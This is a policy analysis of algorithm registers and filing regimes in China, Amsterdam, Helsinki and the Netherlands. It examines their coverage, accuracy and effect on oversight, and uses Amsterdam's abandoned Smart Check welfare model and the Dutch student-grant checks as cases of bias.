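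Filing played a larger part in the 2026 campaign. When the CAC launched the campaign in late April, it said it would examine whether large models complied with the filing rules, along with their safety reviews and training data, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The CAC's account of the first phase lists missing filings and registrations first among the problems. The second phase moved on to false information, violent and vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children.

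| Period | AI products dealt with | Items of content removed | Accounts penalised | Missing filings among the targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | More than 3,500 | More than 960,000 | More than 3,700 | Yes, at least in Shanghai |
| First phase of 2026, reported in July | More than 14,000 | More than 6 million | More than 26,000 | Yes, named first |
| Reported in September 2026 | More than 2,400 websites and apps | More than 5.6 million | More than 49,000 | Not in the announced list |

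The September figures seem to cover the second phase alone, since 2,400 products could hardly be a running total after 14,000.

Each of these totals combines missing filings with missing labels, weak content filters, fake voices and other faults, and the CAC has not published a breakdown, so none of them measures enforcement of the duty to file. "Dealt with" could mean anything from a request for changes to permanent removal. The product counts include AI agents, which on some platforms are little more than chatbots with a user-written name and personality. This may help explain how the authorities dealt with 14,000 products in a few months when the official lists held only about 1,400 filed services and registered applications.

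The only indication of the proportions comes from Shanghai, which reported about 2,700 non-compliant agents taken down and three services penalised over filing or registration in 2025. Some of the agents may also have lacked a registration, so at least three cases involved filing or registration. If other cities were similar, formal penalties for missing filings were a tiny part of the 2025 total.

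Penalties may matter less than the number of companies that filed for fear of them. The lists grew much faster after the 2026 campaign began. From the end of 2025 to 30 April 2026, the CAC added about 30 filed services a month and its local branches added about 24 registered applications, based on the April totals that Zhu and Lü give. Over the next six months, filings doubled to about 63 a month and registrations roughly tripled to about 71.

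The campaign probably deserves some credit, especially for the registrations, because the makers of small apps were the most likely to think they had no duty at all. But the market was also growing, and the CAC had been steering more products towards the lighter procedure. Since a full filing usually takes at least two months, many of the services that completed one in May and June must have applied before the campaign started.

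Local branches used several methods to find offenders. Beijing combined platforms' self-checks with routine patrols, technical screening and following up leads. Jiangsu opened a channel for public complaints, and Guangdong used on-site inspections and summonses. Officials can check the public list to see whether a product found in these ways has a filing number. The list works well for this purpose even though its entries contain little information, because officials only need to know whether an entry exists.

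### The negative list for delivery, ride-hailing and shopping

It is harder to find a case in which officials read a filing, objected to how the algorithm treated people and ordered a change. The most likely place to find one is the CAC's recent work on platforms for everyday services, because the biggest platforms have been filing descriptions of their algorithms for years and the complaints against them are about pay, prices and working conditions.

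The 2022 rules already contained the relevant standards. Article 20 requires platforms that dispatch work to protect workers' pay and rest, and Article 21 forbids unreasonable differences in price based on a customer's habits. The fines in Article 31 apply to a platform that fails to describe its dispatch algorithm, but not to one that breaches Article 20 or 21. Article 32 leaves those breaches to whatever other laws provide.

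In November 2024 the CAC and three other agencies announced a campaign on algorithms, described in TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024). Its targets included harm to delivery workers and higher prices for loyal customers. In January 2026 the CAC followed up with a trial "negative list" of practices that platforms should avoid in food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, online shopping, travel and ticketing. On 3 February it called the platforms to a meeting and demanded that they start applying the list, according to Trivium China's *CAC unveils algorithm negative list for life services platforms* (2026).

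By May, 14 major platforms had introduced 63 measures and made 139 commitments, as TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026) reports. Some of them concern the core of how the algorithms work. Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) lists these among the results:

- Several platforms promised not to assign orders according to a driver's or rider's gender, age or record of accepting orders.
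- Platforms allowed more flexible delivery times and largely stopped fining riders for late deliveries.
- Platforms promised not to charge customers different prices for the same product under the same conditions because of their browsing history, spending or willingness to pay.

If the platforms keep these promises, riders and customers will gain more from them than from any correction to a filing. But the reported results come from the companies and from a regulator with an interest in showing progress. The CAC admitted that some platforms had corrected only selected problems, and that some would not act until their competitors did. It promised special inspections "when necessary" and penalties for serious violations, but announced no penalties in May.

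Nothing in these accounts suggests that the filings played a part. Local regulators told the platforms to check themselves against the list and correct any problems they found. The main complaints, such as riders' tight deadlines, were already public before the first filings.

CAC officials could have searched the "algorithm strategy" section of each filing for any mention of a rider's age or past refusals, and compared the answers of competing platforms. They may have done so. Article 29 requires officials to keep commercial secrets they learn during inspections confidential, and the CAC rarely explains how it chooses its targets, so its silence about the filings is only weak evidence that nobody used them. But a company that assigned orders by age would have had good reason to leave that out of its filing, and it would be strange for a regulator that already had the answer on file to order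 companies to inspect themselves. The negative list is therefore good evidence that the CAC can get large platforms to promise changes to their algorithms, but not that it needs a register to do so.

Filing is much more closely tied to product changes for generative AI, because companies have to adjust models that fail the official tests. But if a problem appeared only after launch, such as bad medical advice to a particular group of patients, the regulator would probably learn of it only through complaints, inspections or the press.

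### Police inspections and the courts

Inspections in 2026 gave some idea of how filed services behave after approval. The cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police, reported on checks of registered AI models and services across the country. According to a summary on the Ukrainian news site Internetua (Syzov, 2026), more than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with the sources, labelling or use of their training data. Over 200 services fell short of national cybersecurity requirements, and one leading developer had failed to supervise the qualifications and training of the outside workers who labelled its data.

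These findings raise doubts about the filing system, since companies must submit their rules for data labellers when they file a generative model. Some companies may have described good practices that they did not follow, or stopped following them once they received a filing number. Reviewers may also have concentrated on the model's answers and paid little attention to its data.

The bureau did not disclose how many companies it had inspected, and Syzov mentions no penalties, so it is unclear how serious the problem is. The police may also have picked companies they already suspected. Even so, they checked more than whether a service had a filing number, and they found faults in companies that the filing procedure had let through.

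Filings could also become evidence in court. An opinion on AI from the Supreme People's Court bases liability for generative software on fault, according to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. A person harmed by a chatbot must therefore show more than the harm. The official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developers and providers owe relative to users.

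Under such a standard, a claimant could argue that a provider who skipped the security assessment was careless, or that the provider's self-assessment proves it knew of the risk. The provider could answer that it had filed, passed the tests and received a filing number, and so had taken the care the state expected. The provider's argument would be easier to prove because its filing number is public, while the claimant would first have to obtain a self-assessment that only the provider and the regulator hold.

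## Amsterdam and Helsinki: the first city registers

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their registers on 28 September 2020, although no law required them to. Unlike China's filings, the entries described software the cities used themselves. The Next Web reported that Saidot, a Finnish company that makes tools for explaining public-sector AI, developed both registers.

Amsterdam began with three entries. One covered cars that scanned the number plates of parked vehicles. Another covered software that picked out keywords in residents' complaints about public spaces and sent each complaint to the right department. The third covered a model that estimated the probability that someone was illegally renting out a home to tourists, so that the city could decide which reports to investigate first (Wray, 2020, *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems*). Helsinki began with five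 entries. Four were chatbots that recommended books or answered questions about parking, maternity care and health. The fifth was a system for managing the city library's collection.

Within a month of the launch, the philosopher Luciano Floridi published an editorial, *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, that listed what the entries covered: how and where the city used each system, which data its developers had trained it on, how they had checked it for bias and other risks, and what people did with its output. The register also named the person responsible and let readers send feedback.

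### What the parking entry tells a driver

Amsterdam's current register entry for its scan cars is titled *Tax enforcement* because a Dutch parking fine is legally a demand for unpaid tax. The city last changed the entry on 13 July 2026.

The entry clearly explains the system's purpose and procedure. The scan cars check more than 190,000 parking spaces. Software finds the number plate in each picture, reads the characters and blurs any bystanders. A national database then shows whether the driver has paid or holds a permit. If so, the city deletes the scan within 48 hours. If not, an employee of the parking operator checks that the software read the plate correctly and looks at the photographs for special circumstances, such as a driver unloading or waiting at a traffic light. In doubtful cases an inspector goes to the spot. The tax office looks up the owner and sends a fine only after these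 checks.

Suppose a resident gets a fine after stopping to unload a sofa. She could learn from the entry that someone should have noticed she was unloading, that she has six weeks to object, and that she can see the photographs on a website. She could also read the city's ethical information sheet on the system, or write to a general address for questions about algorithms. But she couldn't find out how often inspectors fail to notice unloading, how many fines the city cancels, or who made the software. The form has no separate field for bias, and the city left the field for "considerations" blank.

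The entry rates the risk as low and names a misread number plate as the main danger. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reached a different view in its national study of scan cars, *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026). It estimated that scan cars lead to three to five million fines a year and that more than 10% of these are wrong. The cameras generally read plates accurately. Many of the problems arise because inspectors work from photographs, which give them less information than they would have in the street, and people with disabled parking permits often suffer as a result. The authority warned that municipalities wrongly treat accurate plate reading as evidence that the whole process is accurate. Amsterdam revised its entry three months after the study, and the revised version contains the same mistake.

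The authority did not name the ten municipalities it studied, so Amsterdam may do better than the national average. Amsterdam upheld 66% of objections to scan-car fines, according to figures that the public broadcaster NOS obtained from four cities and the magazine LINDA. reported. The share of all fines that are wrong must be much lower, because people mostly object when they think they have a good case. Still, a company that helps drivers object told the magazine that scan cars often fail to recognise situations such as loading and unloading. The register entry mentions this risk only as something inspectors will catch.

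A driver may also never think to check the register. The authority found that most parking fines contain little or no information about the scan car or its algorithms.

### The two registers in 2026

Amsterdam merged its register into the Dutch national one on 1 January 2025, which reduced the city's management costs, according to Digital Government. In April 2026 the Municipality of Amsterdam had 61 entries there, 45 for systems in use, five for systems in development and 11 for systems it no longer used. The systems ranged from groundwater models to a facial comparison tool for catching people who use a lookalike's identity papers. The city had last changed 58 of the 61 entries within nine days in September 2025. That looks more like one big revision than continuous upkeep, although the city updated at least two entries, on parking and crowd monitoring, in July 2026.

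The City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki* had nine entries in September 2026. Eight were chatbots, on subjects from summer jobs to rental flats, and the city had taken one of them out of service. The ninth was still the library system, which tracks about 1.8 million items and helps staff decide which branch should hold them. The register doesn't show when entries were changed, but some of the text is clearly old. The library introduced its system in May 2019, and it is still listed as being in the "deployment phase". The maternity chatbot NeRo, which ipsoeu's *City of Helsinki AI Register* lists among the first five entries, is no longer on the register, and a newer chatbot called Hester answers questions on the same subject.

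The City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services* says the register covers all the AI systems the city currently uses and is constantly updated. That is hard to believe of a register with nine entries, especially since the city's *Get to know AI Register* mentions several current AI pilots across different sectors. Helsinki lists fewer systems than Amsterdam partly because Amsterdam includes algorithms of all kinds, even ordinary engineering software. But Helsinki lists chatbots that follow fixed rules, so an overly strict definition of AI can't be why it leaves systems out.

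Helsinki's entries have one advantage for readers with questions. The City of Helsinki's *Oodi's book recommendation service Obotti* names both the supplier and an individual employee to contact, while Amsterdam's parking entry lists a shared mailbox.

Neither city's entries show how many people read them or send feedback, so there is no direct measure of public use. Nieuwenhuizen (2025) found in *Algorithm Registers* that watchdog groups and oversight authorities do not currently find such registers useful, though having to fill them in may make public bodies more careful.

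### Floridi's case and the reply from Cath and Jansen

Floridi welcomed the two registers as a way to make AI an ordinary public utility. He thought descriptions of parking systems and library chatbots would bring public debate back from killer robots to daily life. He also expected some oversight to follow, because the mere possibility that "someone may be watching" would improve what cities did with AI. He was not worried that the lists were short, since the cities could easily add more services.

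Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, replied on the basis of fieldwork in the Netherlands. They had four main objections.

- The cities had chosen largely uncontentious systems and left out policing and welfare, where algorithms had done the most harm. Because listing was voluntary, they doubted that the cities would ever add the sensitive ones.
- Amsterdam's register covered only the municipality's own systems. Police trials of facial recognition and privately operated scan cars were missing, even where they worked in the same streets as the listed systems.
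- The people likely to watch were a small group of underfunded experts, activists and journalists, who had been watching before the register existed and doubted that it would contain enough information for them.
- A register describes systems that a city has already decided to use. It therefore passes over the question of whether the city should use them at all, and can make them seem normal.

"Dutch Comfort" called praise for such limited transparency "ethics theater". Its title refers to the thought that things could be worse. The paper also reported that Amsterdam's staff knew about the register's limits, so it criticized Floridi's optimism as much as the city.

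Amsterdam officials have since addressed some of these points, though not in reply to the article. They told Digital Government that the city realised early on that publication was not enough, and in 2020 developed a wider set of checks on privacy, bias and legality. One official said the city's quality procedure always starts with the ethical question "should we even want to do this?"

Cath and Jansen, if anything, overstated how harmless Amsterdam's first registered systems were. One of the three entries covered a model for choosing people to investigate, and another covered the scan cars. Even at a tenth of the national error rate, the scan cars would still wrongly fine many people. This strengthens their warning about normalisation, because the city rates the scan-car system as low-risk.

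Their prediction about sensitive systems was wrong for Amsterdam. Its list now includes a form that can automatically grant a benefit to self-employed people, a tool that deducts other income from welfare payments, and another that combines information on households with very low incomes. It also includes data analysis for camera surveillance, banning orders and demonstrations. It does not cover the police, who are a separate organisation. The prediction was right for Helsinki, whose register has no system that helps decide on a benefit or choose whom to investigate.

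A register may list a sensitive system without describing it frankly. Çapkurt (2025), in the Dutch law article *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, recounts a 2023 investigation by the Amsterdam Court of Audit, the city's independent auditor. The city executive maintained that three of its algorithms, which dealt with illegal subletting, illegal passenger boats and benefit applications from the self-employed, did not profile people. The auditor concluded that they did, and suggested that officials and suppliers disliked having their software described as "profiling". Without the auditor's access, a reader of the register would have had little chance of determining whether the algorithms profiled people.

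Amsterdam now also registers some systems run by other organisations. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, anyone who installs a sensor in public space for professional purposes has had to report it to the city since December 2021, and the city publishes the reports in a separate register. The rule covers a company's camera in the street, but not software that works only on stored data.

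It is harder to tell from a list of systems whether a city with a register ever asks if a system should exist. Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud is the best available test, because the city eventually decided against the model.

### Smart Check and its bias tests

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more applications with errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

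Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed the Smart Check model, an "explainable boosting machine" designed to let people see how each characteristic affects a score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender and nationality, but they knew other characteristics could act as substitutes for them.

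The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which raised two problems. If caseworkers had treated one group more harshly, the model could learn to do the same. The training data also had a much higher share of flagged cases than normal practice: more than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

Lighthouse compared the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants by four measures of fairness:

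| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flagged applicants who needed no investigation | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of applicants needing no investigation who were flagged anyway | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure, since flags against them were more often mistaken, and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The measures conflict because the two groups differed in the data. The last two rows imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones were labelled "investigation-worthy" (for the non-Dutch, 17.68 divided by 43.88 gives the 40% that were not). When groups differ like this, no realistic model can be equal by every measure, so somebody has to choose which measures to prioritize.

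Amsterdam chose the third measure, reasoning that a needless investigation does real harm and that every group should bear an equal share of that burden. The first model failed by this standard. In a trial on past applications, which had no consequences for the applicants, non-Dutch people were about 30% more likely than Dutch people to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

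The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few governments do before introducing a model. The caseworkers showed a different bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, they did the opposite. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western nationality and errors, and the gap in wrongful flags by nationality almost disappeared. But the gap by the second measure grew, and so did the difference between parents and people without children, which the city had not checked.

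### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Sources give different start dates for the pilot, from April to June, but it was over by September. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors. Lighthouse thinks a higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but it has no equally simple explanation for the reversed bias.

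The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is more convincing because Lighthouse published its code and the aggregate results. However, it relied on the city to run the tests on the confidential data, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Both accounts agree that the city could not show that the model was free of discrimination, which mattered most for the decision.

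In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later explained that continuing with a model that showed such bias would have been very hard to justify, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The project's manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose bias its own tests had documented.

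The bias results and the alderman's political judgement ended Smart Check, but the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had pressed for this much earlier. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an account by journalists from Lighthouse and two news outlets, reports that city staff presented the plan to the committee in autumn 2021 and that the committee called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. The committee argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers dropped age and some other characteristics in response, but the city carried on with the experiment for another 20 months.

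Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, may have had more effect on the timing. He argued that correcting the bias for migrants as a whole could still leave migrant women worse off, and that no amount of testing would find every such combination. In early November 2023, weeks before the alderman's announcement, he formally recommended ending the project. The elected city council first heard of Smart Check only in March 2023, when the pilot was about to begin, and endorsed the alderman's decision in April 2024, five months after he made it.

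The register seems to have played no part in bringing in a critic or informing the decision. The city submitted Smart Check to the national register in spring 2023, a year after the Participation Council had rejected the project. De Zwart had seen the plan in February through his advisory work. Lighthouse had requested the documents in January under public records law, and the code and test results it received allowed an independent analysis. Neither the journalists nor the city credits the register with either role.

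The prospect of publication in the register could have made the developers more careful, but they had strong enough reasons to be careful without it. They ran their first bias tests in May 2022, long before they submitted the entry, and they already knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. They also had the childcare benefits scandal in mind.

The Municipality of Amsterdam's entry is still online as *Researchworthiness*, an automatic translation of a Dutch term meaning roughly "worth investigating". The city last changed it in September 2025, almost two years after stopping the project, and marked the system "out of use". The text still says that the city will decide on the model's future once the pilot is complete. It also keeps the claims from before the pilot that Smart Check treats almost all groups more equally than the existing process and judges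 applications better than staff do. Because the entry gives neither the pilot's results nor the reason for stopping, a resident who relied on it would conclude that Amsterdam had given up a fairer and more accurate system for no reason.

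## The Dutch national register: coverage, accuracy and the dispute over a legal duty

The Dutch national register grew out of the childcare benefits scandal. For more than a decade, the tax office treated parents as fraudsters over small paperwork mistakes and demanded back all their childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Many families fell into poverty, and some lost custody of their children. A risk model helped decide which applications officials checked, and it treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. In 2020 the data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in January 2021 the government resigned over the scandal. Parents could not find out why officials had picked them, and parliament had no list of similar models elsewhere. Even after the government had screened its algorithms for discrimination, a member of the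 Tweede Kamer, the lower house, complained that the state secretary could not say how many self-learning algorithms the government used.

The government opened the register in December 2022, partly in response to a motion by the MP Jesse Klaver, according to a letter from the state secretary for the interior to parliament about whether registration should become a legal duty (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025).

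### How an entry gets into the register

Any public body, from a ministry to a water authority, may publish in the register, but no Dutch law specifically requires it to. *Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register* (Janssen, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, reports that organisations at the time sent a spreadsheet to a team at the interior ministry, which looked for obvious errors before putting the entry online. Since October 2023, an entry has gone online as soon as the organisation's own editor releases it, according to the Algorithm Register's *Release notes* (2024).

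The editor puts each algorithm in one of three categories. "High-risk AI systems" are defined by the EU AI Act. "Impactful algorithms" covers other software with serious effects on people, including most tools that select people for checks. The rest are "other algorithms". The second category doesn't require software to count as AI, so it would include Norhaven's scoring formula.

A template called the Publication Standard sets the fields for each entry. Version 1.0 became mandatory for new entries in February 2024, but organisations may leave older entries in an earlier format. The web form gives an error message if certain fields are empty. Others are optional in practice, including those for the algorithm's pros and cons and for impact assessments, which can cover privacy risks or human rights more broadly. If an organisation lists no impact assessment, the public page displays "Field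 not filled in". The Algorithm Register entry for Amsterdam's facial comparison tool displays this message, although the city classes the tool as impactful. Readers can't tell whether the city did no assessment or did one without listing it.

Much of the software that municipalities use comes from the same few suppliers, so since 2024 the form has offered descriptions written by suppliers. A municipality that buys a program for blacking out names in public documents can publish the supplier's description with little work, which helps improve coverage. But a supplier doesn't know how a particular municipality uses its product, so the municipality still has to provide the most useful local details.

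### How much of the government is in it

The register has grown quickly, as this table shows. The first figure comes from Janssen, the second from the state secretary's letter and the others from Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026).

| Date | Entries |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | About 160 |
| 1 January 2025 | 675 |
| July 2025 | 1,034 |
| December 2025 | 1,306 |
| 5 June 2026 | 1,450 |

By June 2026, 513 organisations had joined the register. They had published entries on 41 high-risk AI systems, 653 impactful algorithms and 757 others. The interior ministry wants 1,600 entries by the end of the year, according to Digital Government. That looks achievable, although growth has slowed from about 54 entries a month in the second half of 2025 to about 27 in the first five months of 2026.

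*Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), by the Algemene Rekenkamer (the national Court of Audit), is the best attempt to measure what share of the government's algorithms the register covers. The Court asked central government organisations which AI systems they had, and 70 of them reported a total of 433. Only about 5% of those systems were in the register. Some were experiments, which an organisation might reasonably leave out, but coverage in 2024 was still clearly very low. The register has more than doubled in size since then.

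The dashboard also shows gaps in local government coverage. In June 2026, about 150 of the 342 municipalities had no entry, and 58 of those had not joined the register. Maastricht and Zwolle, both cities of more than 100,000 people, had joined but published nothing. Only two of the 25 regional public health services had published anything. Asten, a small municipality in the south, had 13 entries while its much larger neighbour Eindhoven had six, though Asten is unlikely to use twice as many algorithms.

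Ministries with the same low count can also be at different stages of the work. In 2025 the Ministerie van AZ, the prime minister's department, had one entry because it had listed all its algorithms the year before, assessed their impact and found only one that it considered impactful. The Ministerie van VRO, then responsible for housing, also had one entry, but its organisations still had to work through an inventory.

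Purchased software is a more systematic gap. In October 2026 the central government's audit service, the Auditdienst Rijk, published a study of ten central organisations and their register entries. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that five of the ten had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and that two of the organisations called this a blind spot. Officials also did not always know whether the developer or the user of an algorithm should register it, so it goes unregistered if each expects the other to do it. The auditors advised the interior ministry to issue clear rules. Municipalities probably have the same problem, since they too buy much of their software.

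### What the entries contain

Janssen ran three automatic checks on the register in 2023. He counted empty fields, tested whether dates, web addresses, email addresses and algorithm types had the right format, and scored the longer texts with a formula for reading difficulty. (His percentages correspond to 117 entries, fewer than the 160 or so he gives as the register's size.)

More than half of all fields, 54.86%, were empty. The field for describing a human rights assessment was blank in 98.29% of entries. Even Utrecht and Amsterdam, pioneers of transparency, had left 83.33% and 60.71% of their fields empty.

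The scores for correct formatting were also poor, mainly because information was missing. For example, only 8.55% of entries had a valid web address, but 88.89% apparently had none at all, so about three quarters of the addresses that organisations did enter were valid.

A third of the longer texts were simple enough for ordinary readers by Janssen's formula. In his abstract, he instead gives a third as the share that was too difficult, but his scores for individual organisations fit the first result.

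Janssen also found an entry in which the national population register was not used according to one field but was used according to the next. He pointed out that outsiders can hardly check a claim that a person reviews the algorithm's output, because that person may simply approve everything.

The Auditdienst Rijk compared the text of 37 entries with the Publication Standard. As Gemeente.nu summarises the results, organisations nearly always filled in the administrative fields properly, but most of what they wrote in the substantive fields departed from the standard:

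- Under "considerations", where the organisation should weigh the arguments for and against using the algorithm, it almost always listed only advantages.
- Two thirds of the entries had nothing in the field for impact assessments.
- Outsiders could not follow a third of the entries.

The sample is small and includes no municipalities, and the fields have changed since 2023, so progress can't be measured precisely. But the auditors' results suggest that the remaining problem is harder to fix than blank fields. An official can look up a contact address in a minute, but writing down the disadvantages of a system her own department chose takes some courage, and her managers have little reason to encourage her to do it.

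Some organisations may also lack the information they need to write a good entry. In a study published in December 2025, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom used freedom-of-information requests to ask the ten largest municipalities for existing documents about how they managed algorithms. Only Nijmegen answered within the legal limit of four weeks, and the study drew on documents from only Amsterdam, Utrecht, Groningen and Nijmegen. The study, *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities*, concludes that these cities' inventories were in poor shape and that the cities could not always justify using an algorithm.

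Missing the deadline is only weak evidence, since Dutch public bodies often answer such requests late, whatever the subject. More worryingly, the study found from the documents that cities often used their most complex and invasive algorithms on welfare recipients, teenagers and residents of "problem neighbourhoods". The main purpose was usually enforcement, and the cities did little to achieve their stated secondary aim of offering support. Bits of Freedom did not check the documents against register entries, so we can't judge from its study how accurate those entries were. The results do show that the number of entries is a poor guide to openness, since Nijmegen, the only city to answer on time, had four entries in June 2026, while Utrecht had 45.

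Writing register entries seems to have helped one organisation, the Dutch competition and consumer authority. In Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026), two of its employees say the register gave them a clearer picture of which algorithms they use and why. Their account appeared on a government website that promotes the register.

### The dispute over a legal duty

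The Dutch government announced in December 2022 that it would make transparency about algorithms a legal duty. In 2023 Janssen expected the duty within one or two years. The government still says on its page about the register that the duty "is coming".

A large majority of the lower house also supported a motion by the MP Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, the IT news site Computable reported. It called on the government to register every new high-risk algorithm in central government and put it through a human rights assessment. Such a motion puts political pressure on ministers but does not create a legal duty. The ministries responded by agreeing to register at least all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, and some also set targets for impactful algorithms. The Ministerie van EZ, which handles economic affairs, wanted each of its organisations to have published at least one impactful algorithm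 by the end of 2025, if it had any, and aimed for a fully updated register by March 2026.

In January 2025 MPs asked the government to look into a legal duty to register algorithms. The state secretary, Eddie van Marum, replied in September that he did not consider one opportune "(yet)". He argued that public bodies were becoming more careful about algorithms, that the EU AI Act had clarified which uses were risky, and that the ministries had already made commitments. He preferred to develop the government's Algorithm Framework, a guide to the rules for public algorithms, into a standard that independent auditors could use. A municipality's executive, for instance, would present an auditor's statement to the elected council, and the data protection authority would supervise the system. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations also asked the Auditdienst Rijk, the central government's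 audit service, to examine both the framework and the register.

The audit of the framework weakened the case for this plan. Six of the eight central organisations it studied had barely known the framework beforehand, and the staff who built and managed algorithms found it too complex. Only three of the eight could largely demonstrate that their algorithm complied with data protection law. The framework also concentrated on AI and gave less attention to other software, such as the automated risk selection that caused so much harm in the childcare benefits scandal. The auditors proposed a decision tree to help officials find the rules for their type of algorithm. That might make the framework easier to use, but in October 2026 the framework was not yet a working substitute for a legal duty.

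Bits of Freedom wants the law to require registration of high-impact algorithms. The data protection authority (AP) has called on the new cabinet to invest in the register and the framework, and to give regulators more capacity for guidance. It also observed that smaller organisations tend to lag because they have few staff to both use and manage new technology.

This lack of staff is probably the best argument against a broad duty. A small municipality may have nobody who understands the software it buys, and no power to make the supplier explain it. If the law required only an entry, the municipality could comply by copying the supplier's text, and its residents would learn very little. But the argument is much weaker for ministries and large national agencies, which have lawyers and technical staff. Parliament could start with them, or limit the duty to high-risk and impactful algorithms,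 as Bits of Freedom proposes.

Voluntary deadlines seem to have had some effect. The register's largest monthly increase in the year to June 2026 was 81 entries, between November and December 2025, as the ministries' first deadline approached. Few of those entries can have been for high-risk systems, since the register listed only 41 high-risk systems in total six months later. The deadline may also have prompted organisations to publish other algorithms.

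Central government has promised to register its risk-selection tools by the next deadline, the end of 2026. These tools are the most sensitive group, and most of them are impactful algorithms. Two state secretaries confirmed the promise in July in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), a letter to parliament that does not mention a bill to make registration a legal duty. By the same date, central government bodies that use personal data for automated risk selection must also say so in their privacy statements. The government is waiting for a study of algorithms and administrative law before deciding whether officials must tell people that such a tool played a part in a decision about them.

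The letter lets organisations withhold information about their selection criteria if fraudsters could exploit it. The concern is reasonable, because someone who knows that the software checks claims above a certain amount can claim slightly less. But discrimination is also easiest to see in the selection criteria. If an entry for the childcare benefits model had omitted them, the public would not have learned from it that the model used nationality. A legal duty with the same exception could leave the public just as uninformed. One solution would be to give the regulator the full criteria and publish the rest of the entry, much as China's filing system keeps a confidential file for each public entry.

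The EU AI Act will create a separate duty for some high-risk systems, but many algorithms in the Dutch register fall outside that category.

### How harmful Dutch systems came to light

The register did not exist when the childcare benefits scandal broke. A lawyer for some of the parents, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, and a few MPs exposed the scandal over several years, and the data protection authority issued its ruling later.

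Rotterdam's welfare model also came too early for the register to help. The city used it to score welfare recipients and decide whom to investigate for possible fraud. Its inputs included age, gender and command of Dutch. The city's Court of Audit warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and Rotterdam stopped using it that year. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* later obtained the model and showed in 2023 how such characteristics could raise a person's score. Even a thorough register entry would not have been enough for this, because they had to change the inputs and see how the score changed.

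The student-grant checks are a better test, because their bias became public in June 2023, when the register had been open for six months. The education agency DUO pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. It used a simple risk score to decide which of them to check for fraud, partly through home visits. Students scored higher if they were young, in vocational education or registered close to their parents' address. The criteria did not include ethnicity, but together they led officials to check students with a migration background much more often.

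Journalists from the broadcaster NOS, the investigative platform Investico and other outlets asked lawyers about the accused students they represented and found that nearly all had a migration background. The minister stopped the use of the algorithm and ordered an investigation, which confirmed the bias in 2024. The data protection authority then concluded that the checks had been discriminatory, and the government set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students. The evidence came from what had happened to people, which the register does not record. Someone who read the three criteria in a register entry might have suspected the problem but could not have shown how large it was.

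Auditors have found other faults by examining systems directly. In 2022 the national Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms and found that only three met all its requirements, according to Computable. The other six had problems including poor monitoring of their results and risks of bias, data leaks or unauthorised access. These six included algorithms used by the police and the justice ministry's migration department.

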